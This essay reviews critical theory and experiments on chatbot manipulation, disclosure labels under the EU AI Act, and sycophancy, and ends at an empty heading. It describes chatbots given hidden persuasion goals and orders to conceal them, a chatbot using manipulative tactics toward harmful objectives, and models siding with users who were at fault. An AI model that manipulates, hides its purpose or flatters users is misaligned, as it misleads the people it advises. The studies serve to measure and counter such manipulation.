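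According to Black and Johanssen, an ethical chatbot would act more like a good analyst, who declines to be the source of answers so that patients can work out their own. It would have to make clear that it can't replace a human being, and they think ChatGPT can't yet make that clear. When they asked ChatGPT why it pretended to be human, it denied being conscious and, when questioned further, agreed that its humanlike manner made users more likely to come back. They see these replies as ChatGPT partly refusing the role of all-knowing authority.

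That fits poorly with Black's earlier article, in which a chatbot gains authority partly by being open about its limits. Perhaps the difference is between a chatbot that mentions its limits but still answers everything and one that leaves some questions to the user. Without that distinction, designers can't draw clear advice from the theory.

If good and bad answers both make a chatbot look like the big Other, no behavior by users would refute the theory. It becomes testable only if it predicts that people will keep relying on a chatbot for the same kind of question after catching it in a mistake. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, people who often encountered deceptive answers tended to rate ChatGPT as less worth talking to. This looks like ordinary learning from experience, though a rating doesn't show whose advice they took afterwards.

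### Make-believe and persuasion

People often act as if something were true when they know it isn't, and do no harm. Mannoni mentions the spectator at a magic show who doesn't believe in magic but insists that the illusion be perfect. Black describes colleagues who ask about each other's weekends with no interest in the answer. They all know this, and asking still makes the office friendlier. Users who thank a voice assistant or wish a companion app good night may be doing something similar. Their actions don't have to contradict their beliefs, because much of what people do expresses habit or play rather than belief.

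Two people might enjoy a stage mind reader while knowing that the act is a trick. One goes home happy, while the other is so impressed that he hires the performer to choose his investments. Neither believes in telepathy, but the act has affected the second person's decision about something unrelated to the show. Chatbots make this kind of influence easier than theaters do, because a companion app is always available and can sell a subscription in the same conversation, and in the same warm voice, that the user was enjoying as fiction.

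People who read a disclosure and still follow a chatbot's advice may have forgotten the disclosure, or decided that a chatbot on commission could still be right. To show that they were moved in spite of what they know, researchers would need to ask savers, at the moment of decision, how much they can learn about the investment from the chatbot's praise. If savers answer "nothing" and still invest more than a similar group that received no praise, their knowledge has failed to protect them, as happens in experiments where people believe a warning and remain influenced. If they answer that the praise is worth something, they have only judged the evidence differently, and a better explanation might still change their minds. A better explanation would do little for the savers who answered "nothing," who might gain more from added friction, such as a day's delay before the money leaves the account.

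## What critical theorists say critique can and cannot do

If people can know how an influence works and still follow it, scholars who try to expose such influences have a problem. Many of them work in critical theory, a tradition that aims to free people from domination as well as to describe society. Since the 1990s, several scholars in and around this tradition have asked what exposure achieves, and a few have recently asked this about generative AI.

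### How unmasking works

That method is unmasking. A critic takes something that seems natural or neutral, finds an interest it serves, and shows this to the people it misleads. For example, a critic of a savings chatbot would notice that it recommends funds but never mentions paying off debts, and find out that its operator earns money only from funds. The critic would then tell savers, who could ask about their debts.

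The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur used the term "hermeneutics of suspicion" for a way of interpreting what people say by looking for something less flattering behind it, which he traced to Marx, Nietzsche and Freud. *Did Critique Become a Thing* likens it to wearing X-ray glasses, and describes a lingering belief that behind power lies "the script of its operation, just waiting to be exposed." This is literally true of a chatbot with secret sales instructions, because its system prompt is a script and a leaked copy would be enough to expose it. A chatbot that flatters everyone because of its training has no such script, so a critic would have to point to user ratings and a subscription business instead.

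### Suspicion as a habit

The sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found science studies, which examines how scientists establish facts. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam* (2004), he worried that arguments like his own were helping to hide the danger of global warming. The Republican strategist Frank Luntz had advised politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about it, so that the public wouldn't think the matter settled. Latour had also spent part of his career drawing attention to scientific uncertainty, but his aim was to free people from claims accepted as fact too early.

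Latour also noticed that conspiracy theories resemble a crude, popular form of social critique. Critics of this kind and conspiracy theorists both start by disbelieving what people say about their motives and end by explaining everything through hidden powers. The critics blame capitalism or discourse, while the conspiracy theorists blame a small group of greedy people. A neighbor in Latour's village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States in 2001.

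A manipulative chatbot could also use the habit of looking for the interests behind advice. If it secretly sells cryptocurrency, it might invite a saver to ask why banks recommend savings accounts, and point out that they lend the deposits at a profit. That is true, but an interest behind a piece of advice doesn't make the advice bad. Since the bank and the chatbot both have an interest, a saver who has only learned to look for interests can't choose between them. The saver also has to compare fees and possible losses.

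Latour supports his argument with anecdotes, which he admits are "tiny cues, nagging doubts" and not exactly facts. He doesn't show that Luntz or the conspiracy theorists learned anything from critical theorists, and he himself raises the objection that bad people use any weapon at hand. He is still right that suspicion alone doesn't separate true claims from false ones. Experiments would be needed to show whether training in suspicion makes people reject sound advice as readily as bad advice, and he cites none.

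His second complaint is that critics switch between two explanations. When people say that an object such as an idol affects them, the critic replies that it does nothing and that they are projecting their wishes onto it. When the same people say they act freely, the critic replies that forces they can't see, such as class or genes, determine what they do. The critic wins both times because nobody compares the two explanations.

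Commentators on chatbots can easily make the same switch, saying first that the machine only predicts words and that users imagine its warmth, and later that its design controls those users. Both claims can be true, because a program doesn't need feelings for its words to affect people. But the commentator has to say which words have which effect, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they compared five chatbot replies to a user's goodbye.

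Latour wanted to keep critique, but with a critic who is "not the one who debunks, but the one who assembles," bringing together the people and things on which a disputed fact depends. For a companion app, that might mean hearing from lonely users, designers and investors before declaring anyone's attachment an illusion. This is a program for research and public debate, and it offers little to someone who has to decide right away whether to trust a chatbot. *Has Critique Run out of Steam*, a reply from discourse research, defends a more traditional kind of critical inquiry, provided that it does precise empirical work.

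### One way of reading among several

The literary scholar Rita Felski takes up Ricoeur's phrase in *The Limits of Critique* (2015) and asks why critics are so quick to unmask and expose, and what alternatives this overshadows. She describes suspicion as both a mood and a set of well-established techniques. In *Critical and Postcritical Reading*, she writes that recognizing this makes it harder to claim that critique is superior to other ways of thinking. She doesn't reject critique, but concludes that it is "one way of reading and thinking among others: finite ..." (quoted in *Critique and Critical Making*, 2020).

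In the early 1990s, the literary scholar Eve Sedgwick attacked suspicious reading as cruel and politically ineffective, according to Daniel London's essay on Felski's book.

Felski writes about literature, and novelists rarely earn a commission on what their readers do next. A constantly suspicious reader may miss what is good about a poem, but loses much less by reading a sales pitch that way. Her point about mood applies better to chatbots. A saver can distrust a chatbot without examining anything it has said, and the distrust may feel like careful thought. A saver who isn't suspicious at all might compare the recommended fund's fees with those of two competitors and be better protected.

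An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center proposes "allied reading," or reading in solidarity, as an alternative to treating a text as a physician treats a patient or a prosecutor treats a suspect. Applied to people, this approach would mean that researchers ask users of companion apps what they value in the apps before diagnosing a problem.

In *The question of AI authorship*, Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) apply Felski's ideas to text written by language models. They draw on the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued in "The Death of the Author" that a text's meaning doesn't come from what its author intended. They suggest that the AI author is already dead in this sense, because no consciousness is behind the text and readers have to supply the meaning. They repeat Michel Foucault's question, "What difference does it make who is speaking?", and ask whether readers could stop trying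 to decode such writing and pay more attention to how it affects them.

Who is speaking may not matter much in a short story, but it can determine whether savings advice is a recommendation or an advertisement. A text without an author can still have an owner who profits from it. Duman and colleagues recognize that writing has an economic side, which they find disquieting, and they warn that language models can reproduce prejudices from their training text. Their argument is entirely theoretical, and they make much of it through questions. Still, it helps explain how the agreeable chatbot can mislead. A saver who looks for an intention behind its praise will find none, and may wrongly conclude that the praise is impartial.

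### A hold that denunciation doesn't break

In *Capitalist Sorcery* (2011, first published in French in 2005), the publisher Philippe Pignarre and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers argue that critique often does very little for the people it is meant to help. The book's summary reads, "If denunciation were effective, capitalism would have disappeared a long time ago."

They use the term "infernal alternatives" for situations that seem to leave only resignation or a rather hollow denunciation, a definition quoted in a review from the Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy. Their examples include the claim that a country must cut its deficit or lose its competitiveness. A school faces a similar choice when it is told that it must adopt chatbots or leave its pupils behind. Its teachers may see who profits from that claim and still feel that they have to go along.

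Pignarre and Stengers explain this with a distinction between ideology and capture. Ideology is like a screen in front of people's eyes, which a critic can pull aside. Capture takes hold of something that people care about and think with, so it affects their ability to see. Their example is scientists who have learned to dismiss questions from outside their discipline. Many of them admit that their training makes them narrow, but say that good research requires it. A critic who points out the narrowness tells them nothing new. The pattern resembles disavowal, but Pignarre and Stengers look for a remedy in what groups do together.

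They compare this hold to sorcery because peoples who fear sorcerers also learn to protect themselves, while modern people assume they need no protection. In their view, anyone who feels safe is a likely victim, including critics who pride themselves on seeing through everything.

The protection they propose is a set of group techniques, which they call recipes. In some groups of nonviolent activists, one member acts as the "snake," who points out during a discussion that someone has gone quiet or that the group has passed over an objection. This forces everyone to slow down, and the snake doesn't have to explain why the person went quiet. In the women's groups of the 1970s, members told one another about experiences that each had thought unique and shameful, and came to see them as a shared political matter. They think groups should pass on accounts of what worked and what failed, so that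 others can adapt them.

People could adapt these recipes to chatbots. A family could agree that nobody will move more than $1,000 on a chatbot's advice until a relative has asked what the advice left out. The rule works even if the person moving the money doesn't become suspicious in time, and it brings in someone who hasn't just spent an hour in friendly conversation with the chatbot. Users of a companion app who compared messages might discover that a plea each of them thought was personal had been sent to many others too.

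The evidence for such techniques is thin. Pignarre and Stengers cite two political struggles that they call relative successes. Opponents of genetically modified crops showed how little laboratory work revealed about the crops' effects outside it. At the 2003 World Trade Organization meeting in Cancún, the charity Oxfam helped poor countries point out that rich ones were protecting their own farmers while telling others not to. The talks failed, which reopened questions that had seemed settled.

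Both cases involved a good deal of exposure, which seems to have mattered in Cancún because the countries that learned of the double standard could also withhold their agreement. Pignarre and Stengers concede that the causes of the outcome were complicated, and they don't compare groups that used a recipe with groups that didn't. Their claim that collective techniques protect people where denunciation fails therefore rests on argument and a few examples. They ask people to combine critique with learning how to act in a particular situation, not to give it up.

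### When AI shapes the critic

These arguments mostly assume that critics can rely on their own judgment. David Berry is less sure. In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025), he argues that AI is changing the faculties people would use to criticize it.

Berry begins with a change in how companies produce culture. Earlier machines mostly copied and distributed what people had made, while generative models produce texts and images that have no human original. In 2013, automated traffic on YouTube matched human traffic, and some employees feared that the site's fraud detection would start treating bots as real and people as fake. They called this "the inversion." He uses the term for a culture in which people assume a work came from a machine unless someone proves otherwise.

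He gives music streaming as an example. Some operators use software to compose endless background music and fake accounts to play it, so they collect payments with hardly any human audience. He cites an estimate that artificial listening may have made up as much as 10% of all streams in 2021.

Berry contrasts false consciousness, in which people misunderstand their real situation, with "post-consciousness," his term for a condition he thinks AI is producing. In this condition, people who constantly deal with machine-made culture begin to think partly in its terms, and the line between their own thoughts and the machine's blurs.

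This causes two difficulties for unmasking. It becomes harder to say what reality lies behind the appearance, and critics may have picked up their standards from the systems they want to judge. For example, a saver who has asked chatbots about money for years may judge a new piece of advice by a sense of prudence she got from earlier chatbots.

Berry proposes an "inversional critique" that works on several levels at once. The critic looks for traces of the machine in what it produces, studies the technical and commercial systems behind it, and asks how those systems may have affected the critic's own judgment. Berry's model is the German writer Walter Benjamin, who studied the shopping arcades of nineteenth-century Paris as places where architecture, commerce and new habits of perception came together. To analyze an image generator, Berry would examine its training data, the assumptions in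 its mathematics, its interface, its effect on illustrators' work and the look of its pictures. He thinks none of these alone explains the system.

A similar study of a savings chatbot would cover the wording of its advice, the ratings used to train it, any contract with a fund company and the saver's habit of asking the chatbot first. This improves on looking for one hidden interest, because it can explain why a chatbot flatters everyone even if there is no plan behind the flattery. But the study would take a research team, and few savers could do it before deciding what to do with their money.

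Berry analyzed no data for this paper, so his account of what AI does to consciousness rests on argument and illustration. Some of his claims would be easy to test, such as that people struggle to tell machine-made work from human work, but his claim about post-consciousness would be much harder. Schools, newspapers and television have long shaped how people think, and he doesn't say what would show that AI does this in a fundamentally different way. He cites trance-like absorption in TikTok and the spread of "fake news" as signs of post-consciousness, but both could happen without a new kind of consciousness.

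His doubt about critics' faculties also applies to his own diagnosis. He accepts this and asks critics to keep examining themselves, but they would have to use the same faculties to do so. Outside checks seem more promising. A saver who has picked up a chatbot's habits of judgment can still read a fund's fees off a statement, or ask a friend who never uses chatbots.

Researchers could test a more modest version of Berry's theory by asking one group to use a chatbot for financial questions for six months and another to do without, then having both groups look, without help, for flaws in a piece of advice. If the chatbot users found fewer flaws, this would support the part of the theory that matters most for manipulation.

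Berry describes the danger more concretely in *AI Sprints* (2025), which is about using language models in research. He warns against "cognitive delegation," where researchers hand over their interpretive judgment to a model. He had done something similar himself while building software with Google's Gemini, persisting with an approach that couldn't work because the model kept producing more complicated code, with cheerful recommendations. Berry calls this the "competence effect." ELIZA's users had to overlook its obvious repetitions, while a modern model gives many answers that look right, and each one seems to justify the user's trust.

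A model's errors of interpretation can be harder to notice than faulty code, which fails visibly. Berry imagines a researcher who has a model sort interviews about insecure jobs into themes and receives labels like "financial stress" and "work-life balance." The labels look sensible, and the researcher may not notice that they leave out employers' power. The model would then have influenced critical research even though nobody was hiding anything.

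Berry recommends choosing a theory before consulting the model, requesting several readings, asking what criteria it used, and keeping intermediate results that a person can check. Asking for the criteria is probably the weakest of these precautions, because the explanation is another reply from the same model. His evidence is one software project and an invented example, but cognitive delegation is specific enough for other researchers to measure.

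### Critique as collective action

Critique can also be useful without making anyone harder to influence, because the people who act on it don't have to be the people whom the system influences. Even if everyone who tried to say goodbye but stayed to hear the companion's "one more thing" in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues had known exactly what the message was for, the finding would still be valuable to a regulator, who can read the results without being exposed to the message.

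Berry relies on this kind of action at the end of his paper. He lists coordinated strikes against platforms, protests at company offices, disruption of data centers, and campaigns aimed at lawmakers and regulators. He also points to alternatives such as Mastodon, a social network that no single company controls. He doesn't assess how well any of these works, and some, like disrupting data centers, could seriously harm people who depend on the services.

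Public criticism had at least one small success against a chatbot when an outcry led Meta to remove its character Liv. But it didn't create a rule for later characters. That would have taken a law or a lasting change in what the public tolerates.

Companies can also turn criticism to their advantage. Latour cites the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, who argued that capitalism had made good use of an artistic critique that was supposed to destroy it. A firm could advertise its chatbot as the honest one that warns users about manipulation and then sell to them more easily. Berry likewise warns that companies can absorb resistance. A rule that an outsider can enforce is harder to turn into marketing than a general demand for honesty.

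If Berry is right about cognitive delegation, however, regulators and journalists are also at risk, because they use language models. An official who has a model sort thousands of complaints about chatbots may never see the complaints that don't fit its categories. Reading a random sample of the original complaints would be an easy way to check whether this is happening.

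## What a disclosure has to reveal

Regulators who want to protect chatbot users can order companies to post a notice, but they must decide what it should contain. For the firm whose savings chatbot has secret instructions to sell risky investments, an identity disclosure would read "You are chatting with an AI," and an intent disclosure "This chatbot has instructions to sell you our fund." A tactic disclosure would mark a particular remark, such as an invented deadline, as false urgency.

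An identity disclosure takes almost no effort, since a company can write it once and use it everywhere. An intent disclosure forces the company to admit something it would rather hide, and a tactic disclosure requires someone to examine every message. European law now requires identity disclosure, the easiest of the three.

### The rule in Article 50(1)

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Companies may omit it only if the fact is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according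 to the Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "manipulation at scale" among the risks that the transparency rules should reduce. The Commission expects Article 50(1) in particular to help people make informed decisions about what a system produces, avoid relying on it too much and adjust how far they trust it.

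Yet the notice only has to cover the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever the person is talking to. The firm with the secret sales instructions could comply by posting one line saying that its adviser is an AI. The firm might still break other laws. The Commission points out that a system can satisfy Article 50 and still be illegal, and that EU consumer law bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics.

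The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for. If a fund company's agent contacted savers, it would have to name the company but not reveal its instructions. Most savers could guess what the company wanted once they knew its name.

The Commission wants companies to tell people they are dealing with AI unless there is almost no doubt about it. It thinks one prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and companion apps. It also warns of "banner blindness," where people see so many notices that they stop reading them.

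### Telling readers that AI wrote a message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested identity disclosure on 1,601 Americans by varying the label on otherwise identical messages. They chose four policy questions on which few people have strong views: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote one persuasive message on each, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand.

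Participants rated their support for a policy before and after reading the message. One randomly chosen group was told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, and another that a human policy expert had written it. The rest were told nothing about the author. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers explain that they chose unfamiliar topics to give the labels the best chance of showing an effect, since a label can't weaken a message that persuades no one.

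The messages persuaded people, moving their opinions by 9.74 points on average, but the AI label made no detectable difference. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was 0.11 points in the message's favor, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human label, its estimated effect was −1.04 points, with an interval of −2.89 to 0.80. Both intervals include zero. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it.

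Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. In the unlabeled group, only 31% thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest weren't sure. So the AI label gave most of its readers new information, but their opinions still moved about as far as everyone else's.

Older participants may be an exception, since the AI label did worse than the human label among them by an estimated 3 points. But a labeling law would put an AI label where there is now no label, so a comparison between the two labels is weak evidence of what such a law would do.

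A more serious problem is that the label included the word "expert," which might raise trust, while also disclosing that a machine wrote the message, which might lower it. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge this, and the experiment can't show whether the two effects canceled out.

### A plain label and the chatbot's instructions

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared a plainer label with an intent disclosure in live conversations. They recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on a recent OpenAI model and argued for a set position. Using a prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to admit that it was doing so. Participants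 had to complete two rounds of messages and could continue for up to six.

The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a page with the Commission's official "AI generated" badge and an explanation that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the point.

The third group's card had the same badge and explanation, but also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and warned that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinions without admitting it. Below this, participants could read the first part of the chatbot's prompt, word for word. The server running the chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

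Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the fuller card, which included the instructions. After adjusting for starting opinions and differences between issues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the AI label changed the increase by 0.06 points and the fuller card reduced it by about 6.8 points.

An estimate near zero doesn't by itself show that a label has no effect, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. To address this, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand what the smallest effect that matters would be, then assume that the true effect is at least that large and check whether the data contradict the assumption.

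Here the limit was 3.7 points in either direction. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw off the estimate, was 1.23 points. The test counts how many standard errors separate the estimate from each limit:

from −3.7: (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.06

from +3.7: (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 2.96

Both numbers are well above 1.64, the approximate threshold for passing at the usual 5% level, so the data rule out an effect of 3.7 points or more.

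The 3.7-point limit is generous, at nearly 30% of the control group's shift. A label that made a persuasive chatbot a quarter less effective would be useful, and its effect would still fall within that limit. But the result would have passed the equivalence test with limits as narrow as 2.1 points, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence. Gallegos and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, but their comparison of the AI label with no label would pass one with the same 3.7-point limit.

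### Why the label made no difference

Even without an AI label, 98% of the control group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that the chatbot's polished, information-heavy replies made this obvious. Almost 30% of the control group remembered seeing a label that they had never been shown, which is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on people's memory of a notice.

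This can't be the whole explanation, because most readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues would not have known that AI wrote the message, and the label had no detectable effect on them either. Perhaps people judge an argument mainly by its content, so learning that AI wrote it gives them little reason to discount it.

Labeling a picture as AI-generated gives people a reason to doubt what it shows. A picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if it is a photograph of one, whereas an argument for paying college athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. In both experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims that the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

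Results for text vary, though. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The review also covers an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

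The difference may arise because the speaker's identity matters more when people have to take the speaker's word for something. If so, an identity label could be more useful on medical or financial advice than on a policy argument that sets out its evidence. Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label on personal advice.

### What the instructions added

People who read the chatbot's instructions became more aware that it was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in its arguments and found the conversation more manipulative. Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion knowledge predicts this. In the chat, 15.5% of them used phrases of open disagreement such as "not convinced," about twice the share in the other groups. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

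About 79% of this group later remembered the information about the chatbot's purpose, while 1.4% of the group with the plain label wrongly remembered seeing it. To estimate the effect on people who had taken the information in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided the difference in attitude shift between these two groups by the difference in recall:

6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

This assumes that the card had no effect on people who forgot it, which may be wrong, since a warning can make someone wary even if they later forget it.

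The card revealed the chatbot's aim, its general method and its orders to hide the aim. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, but the orders may have mattered a great deal, because people tend to resent having things hidden from them. This is a problem for any law based on the result. Companies that had to disclose a chatbot's purpose would have no reason to tell it to conceal that purpose, so real notices would have no such orders to reveal and might reduce persuasion by much less than half.

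### Naming tactics during the conversation

Smith and colleagues disclosed influence message by message. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden objective and could use 17 manipulative tactics. The researchers gave 250 participants an ordinary chat window and gave the other 238 DISARM, an interface they had designed.

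DISARM first appeared at the chatbot's third reply, with a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the interface. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic had a small tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on the reply to highlight the phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and hidden incentive. They could also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that counted the tactics and incentives so far. The tags came from the chatbot's plan for each reply, because the researchers had found no reliable way to detect tactics from the text alone.

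Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's objective in the control group and 3.3 points in the DISARM group. This is the 78% reduction that Smith and colleagues report:

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 ≈ 0.78

DISARM may have protected people even better than this suggests. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much participants' ratings would have changed without manipulation. They would probably have risen somewhat, because participants chose from the topics they had first rated lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to be higher the second time, even without persuasion. If this drift came to 3 points in each group, DISARM removed nearly all of the chatbot's influence.

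Participants' self-rated confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, though one might expect people to feel less sure after learning that their adviser was manipulating them. Drift could again partly explain this, since topics were also chosen for low confidence. It is also possible that control participants grew surer of their new opinions while DISARM users grew surer of their old ones.

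DISARM users trusted the chatbot's good intentions much less, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the control group (d = 0.84). They were also less inclined to act on its advice, but this difference was smaller (d = 0.52). Smith and colleagues conclude that awareness alone shouldn't count as protection.

The effect on intentions was small compared with the loss of trust, but about as large as the effect on beliefs (d = 0.50). Intentions were measured by asking people whether they planned to act on "at least some" of the advice, and it can be sensible to take a useful suggestion from an adviser one distrusts.

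The timing of a disclosure may matter too. At the end of the study, both groups learned what the chatbot had been trying to achieve. People who had used DISARM still rated the advice worse than people who were only then finding out. A late disclosure may not fully undo a good impression, though some participants may have been trying to stay consistent with the ratings they had given a few minutes earlier.

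### How users answered the chatbot

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. About 40% showed no resistance. Users argued with the content of the advice in 28% of messages, for instance by demanding citations, and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24%, for instance by asking for other options. Only 4.6% confronted the chatbot about its motives, and eight messages ordered it to stop manipulating.

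These percentages include the roughly three in eight messages that people sent before DISARM first appeared. Even if every confrontation came after that, confrontations would make up only about 7% of the later messages. The researchers didn't classify the control group's messages, so the figures can't show whether DISARM made people more resistant in conversation.

Users can discount what a chatbot tells them without accusing it of anything. The share of a person's messages that confronted the chatbot's motives was not reliably related to the direction their beliefs moved. People who went along with the conversation more often did tend to shift further toward the chatbot's objective (r = 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but those who argued may have been harder to persuade from the start.

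### Separating the ingredients

The table shows how much each disclosure changed the average shift compared with no disclosure.

| Experiment | What participants learned | Change in shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An "expert AI model" wrote the message | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI chatbot | +0.1 | −2.4 to +2.5 |
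| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
| Smith and colleagues | The chatbot could be manipulative, with tactics and hidden incentives marked in its replies | −12.1 | −16.3 to −7.9 |

The last two rows don't show that naming tactics works better than revealing an aim, because DISARM did both and began with a blunt warning that might have put people on guard by itself. The chatbots also behaved differently. One supplied facts about public policy, while the other used emotional and social pressure to promote harmful choices. If learning about a speaker's motives reduces the effect of pressure more than the effect of facts people can check, the manipulative chatbot was already easier to counter.

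A better comparison would use one chatbot and vary only the notice. Some participants would learn only that the chatbot might be manipulative. Others would learn its objective, its tactics or both. Another group would see tactic tags attached at random to harmless sentences. If random tags protected people as well as accurate ones, DISARM works by making people generally suspicious, and its users would probably reject good advice along with bad.

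### Ratings after one conversation

All three experiments measured opinions on a slider shortly after people had read a message or finished a chat, and real choices may turn out differently. Labels and a warning made no clear difference in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where people chose real books. That experiment differed from the others in many ways, but it suggests that a notice that steadies people's ratings may not change what they buy.

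Participants also saw each disclosure in a single session. Someone who saw the same warning on every shopping site might soon stop reading it, as people do with cookie notices. But participants couldn't leave the conversation early if they wanted to complete the study, and Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages. In daily life, a person who learns that a chatbot has been instructed to change their mind can close the window, so disclosure might protect people better there than it did in these studies.

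Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A card saying that a chatbot was told to change people's opinions hints at the experiment's purpose, and people who have just been warned may not want to look gullible. DISARM users had even more reason to report that their beliefs hadn't changed, because they had just completed a tutorial about manipulation. A plain AI label doesn't hint at the purpose, which might explain part of the gap between it and the other disclosures.

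Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted open disagreement in the chats, which is some evidence against this explanation because participants wrote those messages before rating the policy again. But they could have been pretending to be vigilant in the chats too. Researchers could check by asking participants about the same policy weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated, or by letting them donate part of their payment to the campaign.

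A smaller shift isn't always an improvement, either. It was one in the DISARM experiment, because the chatbot's objectives were harmful. But the 60 policies in the other experiment came from both left and right, and some of the facts the chatbot supplied may have been worth learning. Neither experiment compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had studied the evidence, as Tarsney's standard would require.

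### A rule about purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising. Political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose the audience, people must also be able to learn the main criteria. These rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a persuasive chatbot to disclose its purpose and instructions, as well as the fact that it is an AI. Like the prompt records that Tarsney proposed, this disclosure would not reveal flattery that comes from training.

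Companies and campaigns would have a strong reason to resist disclosing their chatbots' instructions. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the AI label, and were more in favor of penalizing the campaign. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get the same reaction. A dishonest firm could avoid it by describing its sales chatbot as an impartial guide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which would let an inspector compare the notice with the actual prompt.

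The AI label would still be useful under such a rule because it protects the few people who can't tell that they are talking to a machine, and their number could grow as chatbots improve. People may also have a right to know what they are dealing with.

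## Whether recognising an influence frees judgment from it

People who read the instructions telling a chatbot to change their minds shifted about half as far as people who hadn't read them. In some other experiments, on flattery, writing assistants and deepfakes, warnings barely reduced the influence, or people kept relying on a video they themselves said was fake. The warnings seem to have fallen short for different reasons in each.

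### Chatbots that take the user's side

Warning users about an agreeable chatbot can only make them aware that it agrees too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where forum users had voted that the poster was at fault. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

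Two further experiments tested how such agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single AI reply. In the second, 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves more in the right than the others did, by 2.04 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

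In the imagined quarrels, the comparison group read a reply that agreed with the forum, so the 2.04 points combine the effects of agreement and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. This may limit what any warning can do, because someone who learns to discount the praise still hasn't heard how the quarrel looked to the other person.

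But most AI replies contain information as well as approval, and for many decisions the information seems to matter more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that consulting AI on average brought different people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't reverse it. Politics may be an exception. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025).

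### A warning above the chat

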